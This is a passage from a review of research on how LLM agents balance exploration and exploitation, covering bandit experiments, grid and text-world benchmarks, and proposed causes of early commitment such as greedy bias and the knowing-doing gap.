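*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined skill by having LLMs decide which other agent to rely on, a task that LLM agents increasingly face. In each of 50 rounds, an LLM had to pass a simple arithmetic question to peer A, which answered correctly with probability 0.6, or peer B, which did so with probability 0.5. The prompt summarized each peer's record and reminded the LLM that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored, two of the features that had helped GPT-4 in 2024.

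The researchers ran the task 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The models sent nearly all their questions to A in many runs and to B in many others. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and didn't switch. UCB sent most of its questions to A but still sent some to B. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two, but it also often sent nearly all its questions to one option.

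These mistakes had little effect, because an agent that always asks B loses only five correct answers on average over 50 rounds. The peers were also hard to tell apart. If an agent split its questions evenly, B would still come out ahead about one time in five, so even a careful agent would favor B in some runs. The stronger evidence is how early the models committed to one peer, and how they behaved when the researchers varied A's success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 while keeping B's at 0.5. Across these settings, all three models tended to send nearly all their questions to one peer. That does no harm if the peer is the better one, but when A was right only 10% of the time, Qwen still sent almost every question to A in many runs.

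A follow-up experiment, using success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, tested whether Qwen didn't know a good strategy or couldn't carry one out. In 50% of runs with the usual prompt, Qwen was sending most of its questions to the worse peer by the end. This fell to 23% when the prompt gave the UCB formula and left the arithmetic to Qwen, and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores. With the calculator, Qwen's regret was 9.9, almost the same as the UCB algorithm's 9.8. Qwen could use a measure of uncertainty when it was given one, but couldn't reliably produce one itself.

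### What reasoning models have changed

Models that reason at length before answering misread their records less often and explore more deliberately. They still tend to settle on one option too early on some problems, and they have improved less at choosing what to test than at using the results.

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on two bandit tasks that psychologists had already used with people. They fitted a formula to each agent's choices to estimate how strongly the agent favored uncertain arms (directed exploration) and how much of its behavior was random. In a two-armed bandit with fixed payouts, reasoning made the models' choices less random and more directed. Over 300 rounds, models in their stronger reasoning modes had nearly the same regret as the UCB algorithm.

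This result is weak evidence of a solution because the problem was easy. The average gap between the two arms was about 3.6 times the typical noise in a single reward, compared with about 0.4 times on the five-button problem. One or two trials of each arm usually reveal the better one, so an agent needs little exploration to do well. A separate analysis by the same researchers found that OpenAI's o3-mini cut back its exploration too quickly and settled on arms that did well early, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length, hardly reduced their random choices over time. These faults resemble, respectively, the suffix failures and uniform-like failures of 2024.

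The second bandit had four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds, so an arm that was poor early on could become the best. People had the lowest regret. Reasoning substantially reduced the models' regret, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than UCB and the other standard algorithms. Those algorithms are a weak benchmark here because they assume that average rewards stay fixed. The models still showed almost no effective directed exploration, and they rarely went back to an arm to check how good it was now.

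In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in a game that separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds. Only the final answer counts, so the player gives up no reward by testing a button.

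The researchers divided each player's shortfall from optimal play into two parts. They first calculated how often the player would have been right if it had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it collected. The loss from poor inference is the gap between this rate and the player's actual success rate. The loss from poor sampling is the gap between this rate and the optimal player's success rate. Across eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, reasoning reduced the inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points and the sampling loss by an average of 3.0.

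People were right in about 61% of games, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. An optimal player would be right in 67.8%. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at inference, but poor sampling hurt every model more than it hurt people. Too little reasoning doesn't explain the difference. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning when choosing a button to test, and 2,000 to 5,000 when choosing its final answer.

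The best strategy in this game is to keep testing whichever available button currently looks most likely to be the biased one, so poor sampling is not the same as premature exploitation. Models typically paid too little attention to the evidence when choosing what to test. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost independently of what it had seen. After 15 rounds, its final choice had a 52% chance of being right given the evidence, compared with 80% when it reasoned at length.

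Small models that answer without long reasoning still often have suffix failures. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B for 500 rounds on a bandit with a gap of 0.2. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the model had suffix failures in 90% of 20 runs, compared with 46.5% for greedy and about 1% for UCB. It played the best arm in exactly 10% of rounds overall, which is consistent with choosing one arm at the start of each run and never switching.

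Raising the temperature to 1.5 eliminated these suffix failures. Llama's regret was then 35, lower than the greedy algorithm's 49 but about twice UCB's 18, and it gave more invalid answers. Zhang and colleagues found no systematic change in strategy when they varied the temperature of larger commercial models, so raising the temperature is not a general fix.

Model size alone doesn't predict success. In *TextBandit* (2025), where the feedback came in words instead of numbers, Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89% of the time and the larger Qwen3-8B only 37.5%. The test suppressed written reasoning, but Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason anyway, so its low score may partly reflect the format. A model can also have lower regret and still fail to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained on bandits earned more than the original model but had more suffix failures, which are runs where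 the model never chooses the best arm after a certain point.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent frontier model tested is GPT-5.2, which Harris and Slivkins tested only on exploitation. GPT-5 committed early to one peer, which is the best evidence that the problem persisted after the GPT-4 generation, but this result comes from one kind of task with only two options.

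### Whether meaningless buttons are a fair test

One objection to these experiments is that they prevent a language model from using what it knows. An LLM knows a great deal about movies, tools and households, but that knowledge doesn't help it choose between unlabeled buttons. It can only keep statistics, which a few lines of code do better. The movie and title experiments support this objection, since the models were most useful when the options had meaning.

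Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose bandits because they isolate the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The agent has no prior knowledge to draw on and no long-term planning to do, so if it abandons the best arm, it has failed either to explore or to use what it found. They also regard solving bandits as a prerequisite for harder problems of learning by trial and error.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested what happens when the arms have meaningful labels. The bandit had three arms, which paid 75, 50 and 25. In the main experiments the payouts had no noise, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. The researchers changed only the labels. Some were random strings such as "f4tjo5", and others were the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In one version these words matched the payouts, and in another "Highest" and "Lowest" were swapped.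 The table shows regret on a scale where 0 means always playing the best arm and 1 means always playing the worst.

| Agent | Random labels | Accurate rank labels | Swapped rank labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 (ignores labels) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random labels, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB1. With accurate labels, Qwen went straight to the best arm without needing to explore. With swapped labels, it kept choosing the arm called "Highest" although it paid the least, and it did much worse than an agent choosing at random, which would score 0.5. Gemini was misled less by the swapped labels. But when it had to recommend clothes for a described user and climate, with items of clothing as the labels, swapping the payouts raised its regret from 0.07 to 0.56.

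A warning that the labels might be misleading made the models explore slightly more, and an added instruction to explore had a larger effect. Both usually reduced regret when the labels were wrong and increased it when they were right. The models also generally explored more when the rewards were −25, −50 and −75 instead of positive numbers, although the differences between the arms were the same. They apparently treated a positive reward as good enough to stop searching, even though they had no way to know what a good score was. Each condition had only ten runs, so the large effects of the rank labels are more reliable than the smaller differences.

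These results support using meaningless buttons to test exploration. If Austin and colleagues had used only accurate labels, Qwen would have seemed to solve the problem perfectly when it had only guessed well. In an unfamiliar environment the guess may be wrong, and the agent will find out only if it checks. The objection still holds if the question is how useful an LLM will be in practice, because names and descriptions are usually informative and an agent that ignored them would waste many steps.

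Another limitation of the five-button problem is its noise. An agent has to compare dozens of random outcomes to tell a rate of 0.6 from one of 0.4, and Qwen and Gemini explored well on an unlabeled bandit without noise. In many text adventures and puzzle games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one trial is enough. The difficulty in these games is more often working out which actions remain untested and how to reach the places where the agent can try them.

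## Measuring exploration where actions change what can be seen

In a bandit problem, a researcher can see poor exploration directly, because the agent stops playing an arm it has barely tried. It is harder to spot in an environment with rooms and locked doors. If an agent runs out of steps before opening a door, it may never have found the key, which is a failure to explore, or it may have picked up the key and forgotten where the door was, which is a failure to exploit. Both runs count as failures in the success rate. Total reward is also a poor guide, because an agent that gives up reward to learn about its surroundings earns less in the short term than one that repeats what it knows.

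Researchers have tried to separate exploration from exploitation by judging each move, by calculating what the agent could have earned with the knowledge it had, and by questioning the agent afterwards.

### A grid with a hidden set of tasks

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM agents on a grid map that is revealed one cell at a time. On each cell, the agent learns which directions are open and whether the cell holds a task. It wins by completing a goal task, which depends on other tasks. In a cooking version, making tomato pasta requires finding pasta and tomato sauce first. A task may require all of its prerequisites or only one of them.

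An agent that finds a task learns the names of the tasks directly before and after it, but not where they are. If the prerequisites are complete, stepping on the task's cell completes it. Otherwise, the agent has to complete them elsewhere and come back. It therefore has to explore to find tasks, and exploit what it remembers to return to tasks that have become possible. In the main experiments, the tasks had random names such as "D7UX", so the models could not guess anything from them. Each map had four, six or eight tasks, and an agent could take up to three times as many steps as there were open cells.

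Frontier cells are those the agent knows it can enter but hasn't yet. Pending tasks are those it has found and could now complete. At any moment, the frontier cells and pending tasks together determine which cells are worth heading for (the targets) and what kind of action the situation calls for.

| Case | Situation | Targets | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No task is pending | Frontier cells | Exploration |
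| 2 | The goal is pending | The goal | Exploitation |
| 3 | Other tasks are pending and no frontier is left | Pending tasks | Exploitation |
| 4 | Other tasks are pending and some frontier is left | Both | Either |

Case 4 allows either action because the better choice depends on parts of the map that the agent hasn't seen. For example, the agent might choose between a known five-step path to a pending task and a seven-step path through five new cells, which might reveal something useful or nothing.

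### Finding the wasted moves

Park and colleagues wanted to count as errors only the moves that no reasonable strategy would make. Their first test is whether a move has gain, meaning that it enters a target cell or brings the agent closer to at least one target. A move without gain is an error.

Gain alone misses some obvious waste. In a corridor with a frontier cell at each end, every step brings the agent closer to one end or the other, so it could pace back and forth forever without an error. The stale score catches this. It covers the moves since the agent last made progress, by entering a new cell or completing a pending task, and it is the sum of three counts:

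- **Loops:** the number of independent loops in the agent's path, which equals the number of different edges it has crossed, minus the number of different cells it has visited, plus 1. An edge is the connection between two neighboring cells.
- **Repeated edges:** the crossings of each edge beyond the second.
- **Repeated cells:** the visits to each cell beyond the second.

A move that makes progress is never an error. A move that has gain is an error only when there are several targets and the move raises the stale score. The allowance of two lets an agent look into a dead end and come back. It comes from classical work on exploring unknown graphs, where the best methods cross each edge at most twice.

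For example, an agent starts on cell 4 of a row of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7. Task A is on cell 6 and has no prerequisites. Task B is on cell 3 and requires A. The goal is on cell 2 and requires B.

| Moves | What happens | Case | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4→3→2 | The agent finds B and the goal but can't complete either | 1 | None |
| 2→3→4→5→6 | It goes back past the start and completes A | 1 | None |
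| 6→5→6 | It sets off toward B and turns back | 4 | None |
| 6→5 | It crosses the same edge a third time, so the stale score rises from 0 to 1 | 4 | Both kinds |
| 5→4→3 | It completes B | 4 | None |
| 3→4 | It moves away from the goal | 2 | Exploitation |
| 4→3→2 | It completes the goal | 2 | None |

An error in Case 4 counts as both an exploration error and an exploitation error because the agent could have done either. The exploration error rate is the share of steps in Cases 1 and 4 that are errors, here 1 of 11, or 0.09. The exploitation error rate is the same share for Cases 2, 3 and 4, here 2 of 8, or 0.25.

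The metric is lenient. An agent that circles a block of four familiar cells, with several targets elsewhere, gets one error when it closes the loop and one more on the second lap, and only from the third lap on does every move count as an error. An agent that visits the frontier in an inefficient order may get no errors, since each move leads toward something new. A low exploration error therefore shows that the agent wastes few moves, but not that it chooses the most informative ones.

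### What distinguished the successful agents

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on nine kinds of map, with three random seeds for each. The best models succeeded in every run. Across the 13 models, a linear fit of success rate against the logarithm of exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success (R² = 0.947). The fit for exploitation error accounted for almost none of it (R² = 0.006).

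An agent that discovers few tasks has few chances to mishandle them, so it can have a low exploitation error and still fail. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the result fits the structure of their environment, where no agent can reach the goal without first finding the tasks it depends on. Failure may also cause some of the error, because a lost agent keeps moving until its steps run out and so has more time to wander.

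The exploitation measure may also be weaker than the exploration measure. If both measures work, maps that require more of either behavior should produce more errors of that type. A separate check with GPT-4.1 found this pattern for exploration, but not clearly for exploitation.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in 100% of runs and spent similar shares of their steps exploring until about halfway through. After that, Claude tended to head straight for a known goal, while Gemini kept entering new cells on the way. In one run, Claude avoided unvisited cells even though a path through them was no longer than the familiar one, so it missed information it could have gathered without extra steps. This did no harm in that run, but it could on a map where Claude still needed to find something.

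Such differences can also increase the number of actions an agent takes. In *DetourBench* (2026), five models solved the same eight tasks in all three attempts. On a task that requires at least 15 actions, the models averaged between 17.0 and 21.7. Neither the most nor the least efficient model repeated an action or made an invalid one, so the extra actions were valid but unnecessary exploration. *DetourBench* selected tasks partly because they separated the models, so this result doesn't show how common such differences are. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark also takes into account how many actions an agent uses.

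### Prompts, bookkeeping and names

Park and colleagues report on their project page that adding one sentence to GPT-4.1's prompt, telling it to prioritize unvisited cells, raised its success rate from 63% to 80% and lowered its exploration error from 0.123 to 0.099. A sentence telling it to prioritize tasks it could already complete produced the lowest exploitation error, but the exploration prompt led to the most successes.

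Changing the harness helped more. After every step, a simple program added a summary to the prompt of the visited cells, the frontier, the obstacles, the tasks found so far and the tasks ready to complete. The table shows the results, with 27 runs per row.

| Model | Summary | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
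| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |

(GPT-4.1's exploration error without help differs between the prompt and harness experiments, so the figures are comparable only within each one.)

The agent could have worked out everything in the summary from its own history. Much of what the metric counted as exploration error in these two models therefore occurred because they lost track of which cells were new, though they were apparently willing to visit new ones. GPT-4 had a similar problem on the five-button bandit, where it did better with a table of averages than with a list of rounds.

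Park and colleagues also restored meaningful names on four maps where the agent had to cook a pasta dish. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 45% of runs with names such as "Tomato Pasta" and 15% with random codes, and the names reduced its exploration error from 0.284 to 0.177. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 25% of runs in both conditions, but with names its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241 and its exploitation error fell from 0.091 to 0.015. Park and colleagues conclude that the names helped GPT-4.1 search but drew Gemini toward what it had already found. Each condition had only 20 runs, so GPT-4.1 succeeded nine times instead of three, and some of that improvement could be luck.

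Park and colleagues warn against ranking models by these error rates and recommend reading the rates alongside the success rate, as a description of how an agent behaves. The error rates depend on how many steps an agent spends in each case, which depends on the path it has taken. Two agents on the same map can face quite different situations after a few moves, and so can two runs of the same model.

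### What the agent could have earned

In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) measure exploration by what an agent has discovered instead of how it moves. Their agents went through doors in a set of rooms and collected balls worth 1 to 10 points each. An episode ended when the agent had three balls or ran out of steps. The layout stayed the same for 20 episodes, and the researchers prompted the agent to gather information that would help it earn more points.

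After each episode, a program calculated the highest reward that anyone could earn using only the balls and paths the agent had discovered. Grams and colleagues call this the optimal exploitation return. If R is what the agent actually earned, R_known is the optimal exploitation return and R* is the highest reward possible with full knowledge of the map, then

exploration gap = R* − R_known

exploitation gap = R_known − R

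The two gaps add up to the total missing reward, R* − R. The program exploits perfectly, so it misses reward only because of what the agent hasn't found.

In an example from Grams and colleagues, the maximum reward is 15 points. An agent earns 9, the best it can do with what it knows, so all 6 missing points belong to the exploration gap. In the next episode, it tries a new route and earns only 3, but it learns enough to earn 12 in future. The missing reward has doubled to 12 points, of which 3 are now exploration gap and 9 are exploitation gap. Judged by reward alone, the agent got worse, but it halved the exploration gap. It gave up those 9 points to get the information, so when an agent's job is to explore, a large exploitation gap does not necessarily mean it made a mistake.

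The table shows the gaps in the last episode as a share of the maximum reward, averaged over grids of 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 rooms. Coverage is the share of the environment that the agent had seen. An earlier version of the paper lists it for each grid size. The models date from 2024 or before, so the scores are out of date, but they show what the split can reveal.

| Agent | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Coverage, 4 × 4 | Coverage, 7 × 7 |
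|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 0.38 | 93% | 76% |
| Mistral Large | 0.07 | 0.26 | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.30 | 88% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 | 61% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 45% | 22% |
| Random moves | 0.32 | 0.53 | 79% | 56% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed less total reward than o1-mini, so it would rank higher by reward. But it explored much less, and did well by making good use of what it had discovered. Only o1-mini, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro explored clearly better than an agent moving at random. Across all the models, better exploration correlated with better reasoning and language understanding.

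Most models covered a smaller share of the larger grids, where reaching an unseen room takes more moves. The random agent also covered a smaller share, so some of the drop comes from the size of the map. But Gemini's coverage fell from above the random agent's to well below it. Exploration gaps were even larger in mazes, where an early turn determines which places the agent can reach before the episode ends. The gap in mazes was 0.24 for o1-mini and 0.45 for Claude, which did no better than the random agent.

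The earlier version of the paper also tested whether the models couldn't explore or just didn't. On the 7 × 7 grid, a prompt that asked for exploration without mentioning the task reduced Claude's exploration gap from 0.29 to zero and GPT-4o's from 0.26 to 0.06. Both then earned much less while exploring. These models could evidently explore a grid of that size, but explored less when the prompt also mentioned reward. Mistral 7B's gap fell only from 0.71 to 0.57, so the smallest models seem to have also lacked the ability to explore.

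This method requires calculating the best possible use of the agent's knowledge, which is impractical in most environments. When Grams and colleagues used Llama 3.3 for this instead of an exact program, the results were no longer reliable. The balls were also scattered at random, so the best strategy was to see everything, whereas exploring a real house or codebase well includes knowing which places to skip.

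### Asking the agent what it learned

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) let agents act in a text world and then quiz them about it. Their method, Task2Quiz, uses 30 game worlds with between 3 and 20 rooms. The tasks in each world, such as fetching a key from the canteen, are chosen so that an agent that completes them all will pass through every reachable room and handle every important object. The 1,967 quiz questions cover where things are, which rooms connect, what direction one room is from another, which key fits which lock, and whether something is locked or open.

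An agent can't know what is in a kitchen it never entered. Each question therefore has a prerequisite, such as having visited the kitchen. If the agent's record doesn't meet the prerequisite, the correct answer becomes "non-answerable".

The table shows the scores of agents that kept their full history in the prompt, in percent.

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz overall | Location questions | Property questions |
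|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |

Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks but got the highest quiz score. Liu and colleagues take such differences as evidence that completing tasks and understanding the environment are separate achievements. GLM-4.6, for instance, completed every task in the easy worlds and far fewer in the hard ones, while its quiz score barely changed.

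Models did fairly well on location questions, which they could often answer from a single observation. They did worst on properties such as whether a box is locked, which an agent discovers only by trying to open it. Three add-on memory systems did not consistently raise quiz scores. Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that exploration is a tighter bottleneck than memory retrieval. They suggest that agents learn to finish a task in as few steps as possible and so leave much of the world unexamined.

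The conclusion is plausible, but the quiz supports it only indirectly. The scoring rule is designed not to penalize an agent for what it never had a chance to see, so an agent that never touched the box gets full marks for answering "non-answerable". Models did poorly on property questions even when that was the right answer, because they guessed about things they hadn't checked instead of recognizing that they didn't know. The same rule makes Qwen's high score hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that models often got credit on connection and direction questions by correctly answering that they couldn't know, so a model that saw less of the world may have had an easier quiz.

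An agent with only one task also has little reason to test every box. Leaving boxes untested hurts its performance only if a later task depends on what was inside, much as exploring in a bandit problem helps only if enough rounds remain.

### Where finding the information is not the main problem

Exploration is less of a bottleneck for agents that search for information online. *SearchAuditor* (2026) traced the failures of eight search agents and found that only 22.8% happened because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. In 25.0% of failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved. Agents that searched more missed the evidence less often, but they more often mishandled the candidate answers or ignored one of the question's conditions. Exploration may have predicted success so much better on Park and colleagues' grid because an agent there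 has to walk to every cell, whereas a search engine can bring up a distant page in one step.

Agents can also explore for too long. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of web agents on the same task, matching them wherever they reached the same state. Some failed runs ended too early, mostly because the agent hadn't examined the current page closely enough or looked at alternatives. Others continued past the point where a successful run would have finished. OpenAI's computer-using agent, for example, kept gathering evidence and refining its queries. A prompt that urges more exploration might help the runs that ended too early, but it would probably prolong the ones that already ran too long.

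## Why language models stop exploring too early

An agent that settles on a poor course of action may have failed to look for a better one, or may have found a better one and failed to use it. Researchers have proposed several causes for these failures, some much better supported than others.

### Favoring and copying past choices

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on 64 ten-armed bandits for 50 rounds each. They measured action coverage, the share of arms tried at least once. With written reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model covered 40% of the arms, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models covered 65%. Without written reasoning, all three covered about 25%. The UCB algorithm tries every arm in its first ten rounds, whereas the Gemma models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds and kept returning to the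 best of those they had tried.

In the most informative test, the agent tried every arm before choosing freely. This improved performance more than anything else the researchers added, and the largest model then came close to UCB. That model could evidently use the rewards once it had them, so its main problem on these bandits was that it explored too little.

The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to copy the most frequent choice in its history. Schmied and colleagues wrote histories of random choices that ended with one arm repeated up to 100 times, then asked the model for its next choice. The 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and tended to choose greedily instead. The researchers suspect that the copying comes from pre-training, since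 networks that learn by imitating recorded behavior show a similar bias, but they didn't test this by changing the pre-training. Such copying can't explain much of the early commitment in larger models.

### Stating the right choice and making another

In another test, the largest Gemma model had to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's value and act on the result. Its calculation gave the correct arm in 87% of its answers, but it chose that arm in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them (64% according to the paper's introduction), it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. Researchers call this mismatch the knowing-doing gap.

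Under the paper's definitions, a greedy choice is a mistake only if the model has never tried the arm with the highest value, so the gap in this test is mostly a failure to try new arms. The percentages may also overstate the number of separate mistakes. Standard UCB ranks an untried arm first until the agent plays it, so a model that neglects one arm can repeat the same mistake in every remaining round.

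Smaller models often get the calculation itself wrong. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B with three arms. The model reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and acted on that reasoning 41.6% of the time, not much more than the one-third expected from random choices. But the same model followed UCB well when Choi and colleagues supplied the scores.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that models may fail to carry out a strategy because they are bad at acting randomly. The models tested failed to sample correctly even from fairly simple probability distributions because they had trouble generating the random numbers. This could explain trouble with Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy, but not the Gemma result with UCB, which needs no random draws.

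A model's written output is also an imperfect guide to the information it has. In games with hidden information, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that researchers could read an opponent's strategy from a model's internal activity more accurately than the model could state it. The models also used such information unreliably when they chose their moves. Even a clear mismatch between reasoning and action doesn't show how much reward the agent loses as a result. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that measuring this loss requires knowing what a correct conclusion was worth, which means comparing the agent with an ideal player that has exactly the same information. Earlier studies of this mismatch did not make that comparison.

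### What fine-tuning reveals about the cause

Schmied and colleagues then used RL to fine-tune the two smaller Gemma models on their own written reasoning, rewarding them for the payouts they earned. Regret fell for both. The smallest model's coverage of ten arms first dropped, then rose to about 12 percentage points above its starting level. The model also became less likely to copy the most frequent arm in the history. When that arm was repeated up to ten times, the share of choices that went to it fell from 70% to 35%, but the share stayed high after many repetitions. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried arm the model chose during training raised coverage further, from about 50% to 70%.

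In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the smallest model to imitate recorded runs of UCB, and its regret became comparable to UCB's. This shows that a model of that size can implement a good exploration strategy for these bandits, and that its original behavior was a result of its training. However, the effect of RL depends on what the reward requires. Ye and colleagues found that RL that rewarded task success reduced Qwen3-4B's exploration coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%.

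These results come from small and medium-sized models released in 2024, in runs of only 50 rounds. They are good evidence that greedy choices caused those models' high regret, but weaker evidence about newer models trained to reason at length. Even in this experiment, doubling the limit on written reasoning during RL from 256 to 512 tokens let the smallest model do about as well as the fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter one.

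### Choosing before working out what will be useful

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) looked for a cause inside the network. They used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements in pairs to make new ones, such as steam from water and fire. The game has 720 elements, and only about 1.3% of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so combining elements at random soon stops being effective. The table shows the average number of elements players had after 500 turns.

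| Player | Elements |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, reached roughly the human level.

The researchers estimated how much two properties of an element affected whether a player chose it. The first was uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has rarely used, much like the bonus in UCB. The second was empowerment, which is high for elements that open up many others. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People considered both properties. GPT-4o and the Llama models gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. A higher temperature led the models to try more new pairs, but most of those pairs produced nothing. These models still explored, but they often tried the wrong things and repeated pairs they had already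 tried.

Pan and colleagues wanted to know whether the models lacked information about empowerment or failed to use it. They examined the larger Llama model, which processes text through 80 layers in sequence. On each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates the layer's activity into simpler components. The component that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1, and the one that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73). The one that best tracked empowerment was much later, in layer 72 (correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude that the model "thinks too fast", choosing before it has processed which elements will be useful later.

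This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A model produces its answer only after the last layer, so a signal in layer 1 that predicts the choice doesn't show that the choice is already final. When the researchers switched off the empowerment component, the model relied on empowerment even less, which suggests that the late information did affect its choices. Strengthening the component didn't improve performance. Switching off the uncertainty component made most of the model's moves invalid, so that test provides little evidence about exploration. In the smaller Llama model, which has 32 layers, uncertainty peaked in layer 7, choice in layer 15 and empowerment in layer 22, and switching off the empowerment component had little effect.

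The success of o1 is consistent with the timing explanation but doesn't prove it. A model that reasons in writing runs through all its layers again for each token, so something it works out in a late layer can influence the next words and eventually the choice. In one turn, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed its past attempts, noted that combining "village" and "water" had failed, and combined "city" and "water" to try to make a port. That also failed, but it was new and sensible. The researchers did not examine the internals of either reasoning model, and o1 may have seen some of the game's recipes in its training text. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step and avoid repeats raised its average only from 35 elements to 43, a difference that could be due to chance.

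### How people explore differently

People use both random and directed exploration, and psychologists have developed tasks to tell the two apart. In the Horizon Task, described in *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), a player chooses between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, for example one on the left machine and three on the right. The player then gets either one free choice or six. Learning more about the left machine is useful only in the longer game, so a player who picks it more often there than in the shorter game is seeking information, which is directed exploration. If each machine has been played twice, more variable choices in the longer game indicate random exploration.

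Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 this task in 2023 and, according to Zhang and colleagues, found little directed exploration. Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, which used other bandits, shows what was missing. They gave each arm the score

Q + φS + ρR

where Q is the player's estimate of the arm's reward, S is the uncertainty of that estimate, and R is 1 if the player chose the arm in the last round and 0 otherwise. The higher an arm's score, the more likely the player is to choose it. In the four-armed bandit with drifting rewards, the average values for people were about 0.9 for φ and 5.4 for ρ. If two arms looked equally good but one estimate was 5 points more uncertain, a typical person treated the uncertain arm as if it paid about 4.4 points more. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, φ was negative even when they reasoned in writing, so uncertainty counted against an arm.

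People also chose the best-looking arm at a fairly steady rate throughout the task, while the models' rate peaked around round 50 and then fluctuated. Zhang and colleagues think that the models committed to certain arms early, as if the rewards were fixed, and adjusted only after a lot of evidence that the rewards were changing. UCB, which is designed for fixed rewards, had a similar early peak. But the models without extended reasoning also made more random choices than people did, so a preference for the best-looking arm doesn't fully describe their behavior.

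Guiomar and colleagues had people and language models play a game in which they had to find a biased button. Compared with optimal play, people lost 1.5 percentage points by testing the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusions. Models using extended reasoning showed the opposite pattern, losing an average of 5.1 points by testing the wrong buttons and 2.9 by drawing the wrong conclusions. People were especially good at choosing a useful alternative when the button they most wanted to test was unavailable.

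Models may commit early because they give too much weight to early evidence. In the same study, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b did this when it used little reasoning. In one game, the evidence favored button C until about round 11 and then button A. With little reasoning, the model's internal activity stayed close to its usual pattern for C until the end. With extended reasoning, it moved to the pattern for A by round 14. This is a single example, and the researchers didn't test whether altering the activity would change the model's choice. Across models, though, extended reasoning generally led to more equal weighting of early and late evidence.

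*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, argues that LLM agents lack a more basic ability, curiosity. By its definition, a curious agent keeps a predictive model of its environment, chooses actions to improve that model, and updates it with the results. The paper claims that current agents only change how they sample from a fixed distribution. The temperature results fit this argument, since more randomness didn't make the models explore more usefully. But reasoning models in the button game updated their conclusions well, though they used them poorly when choosing what to test.

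### Overlooking what the agent did not expect

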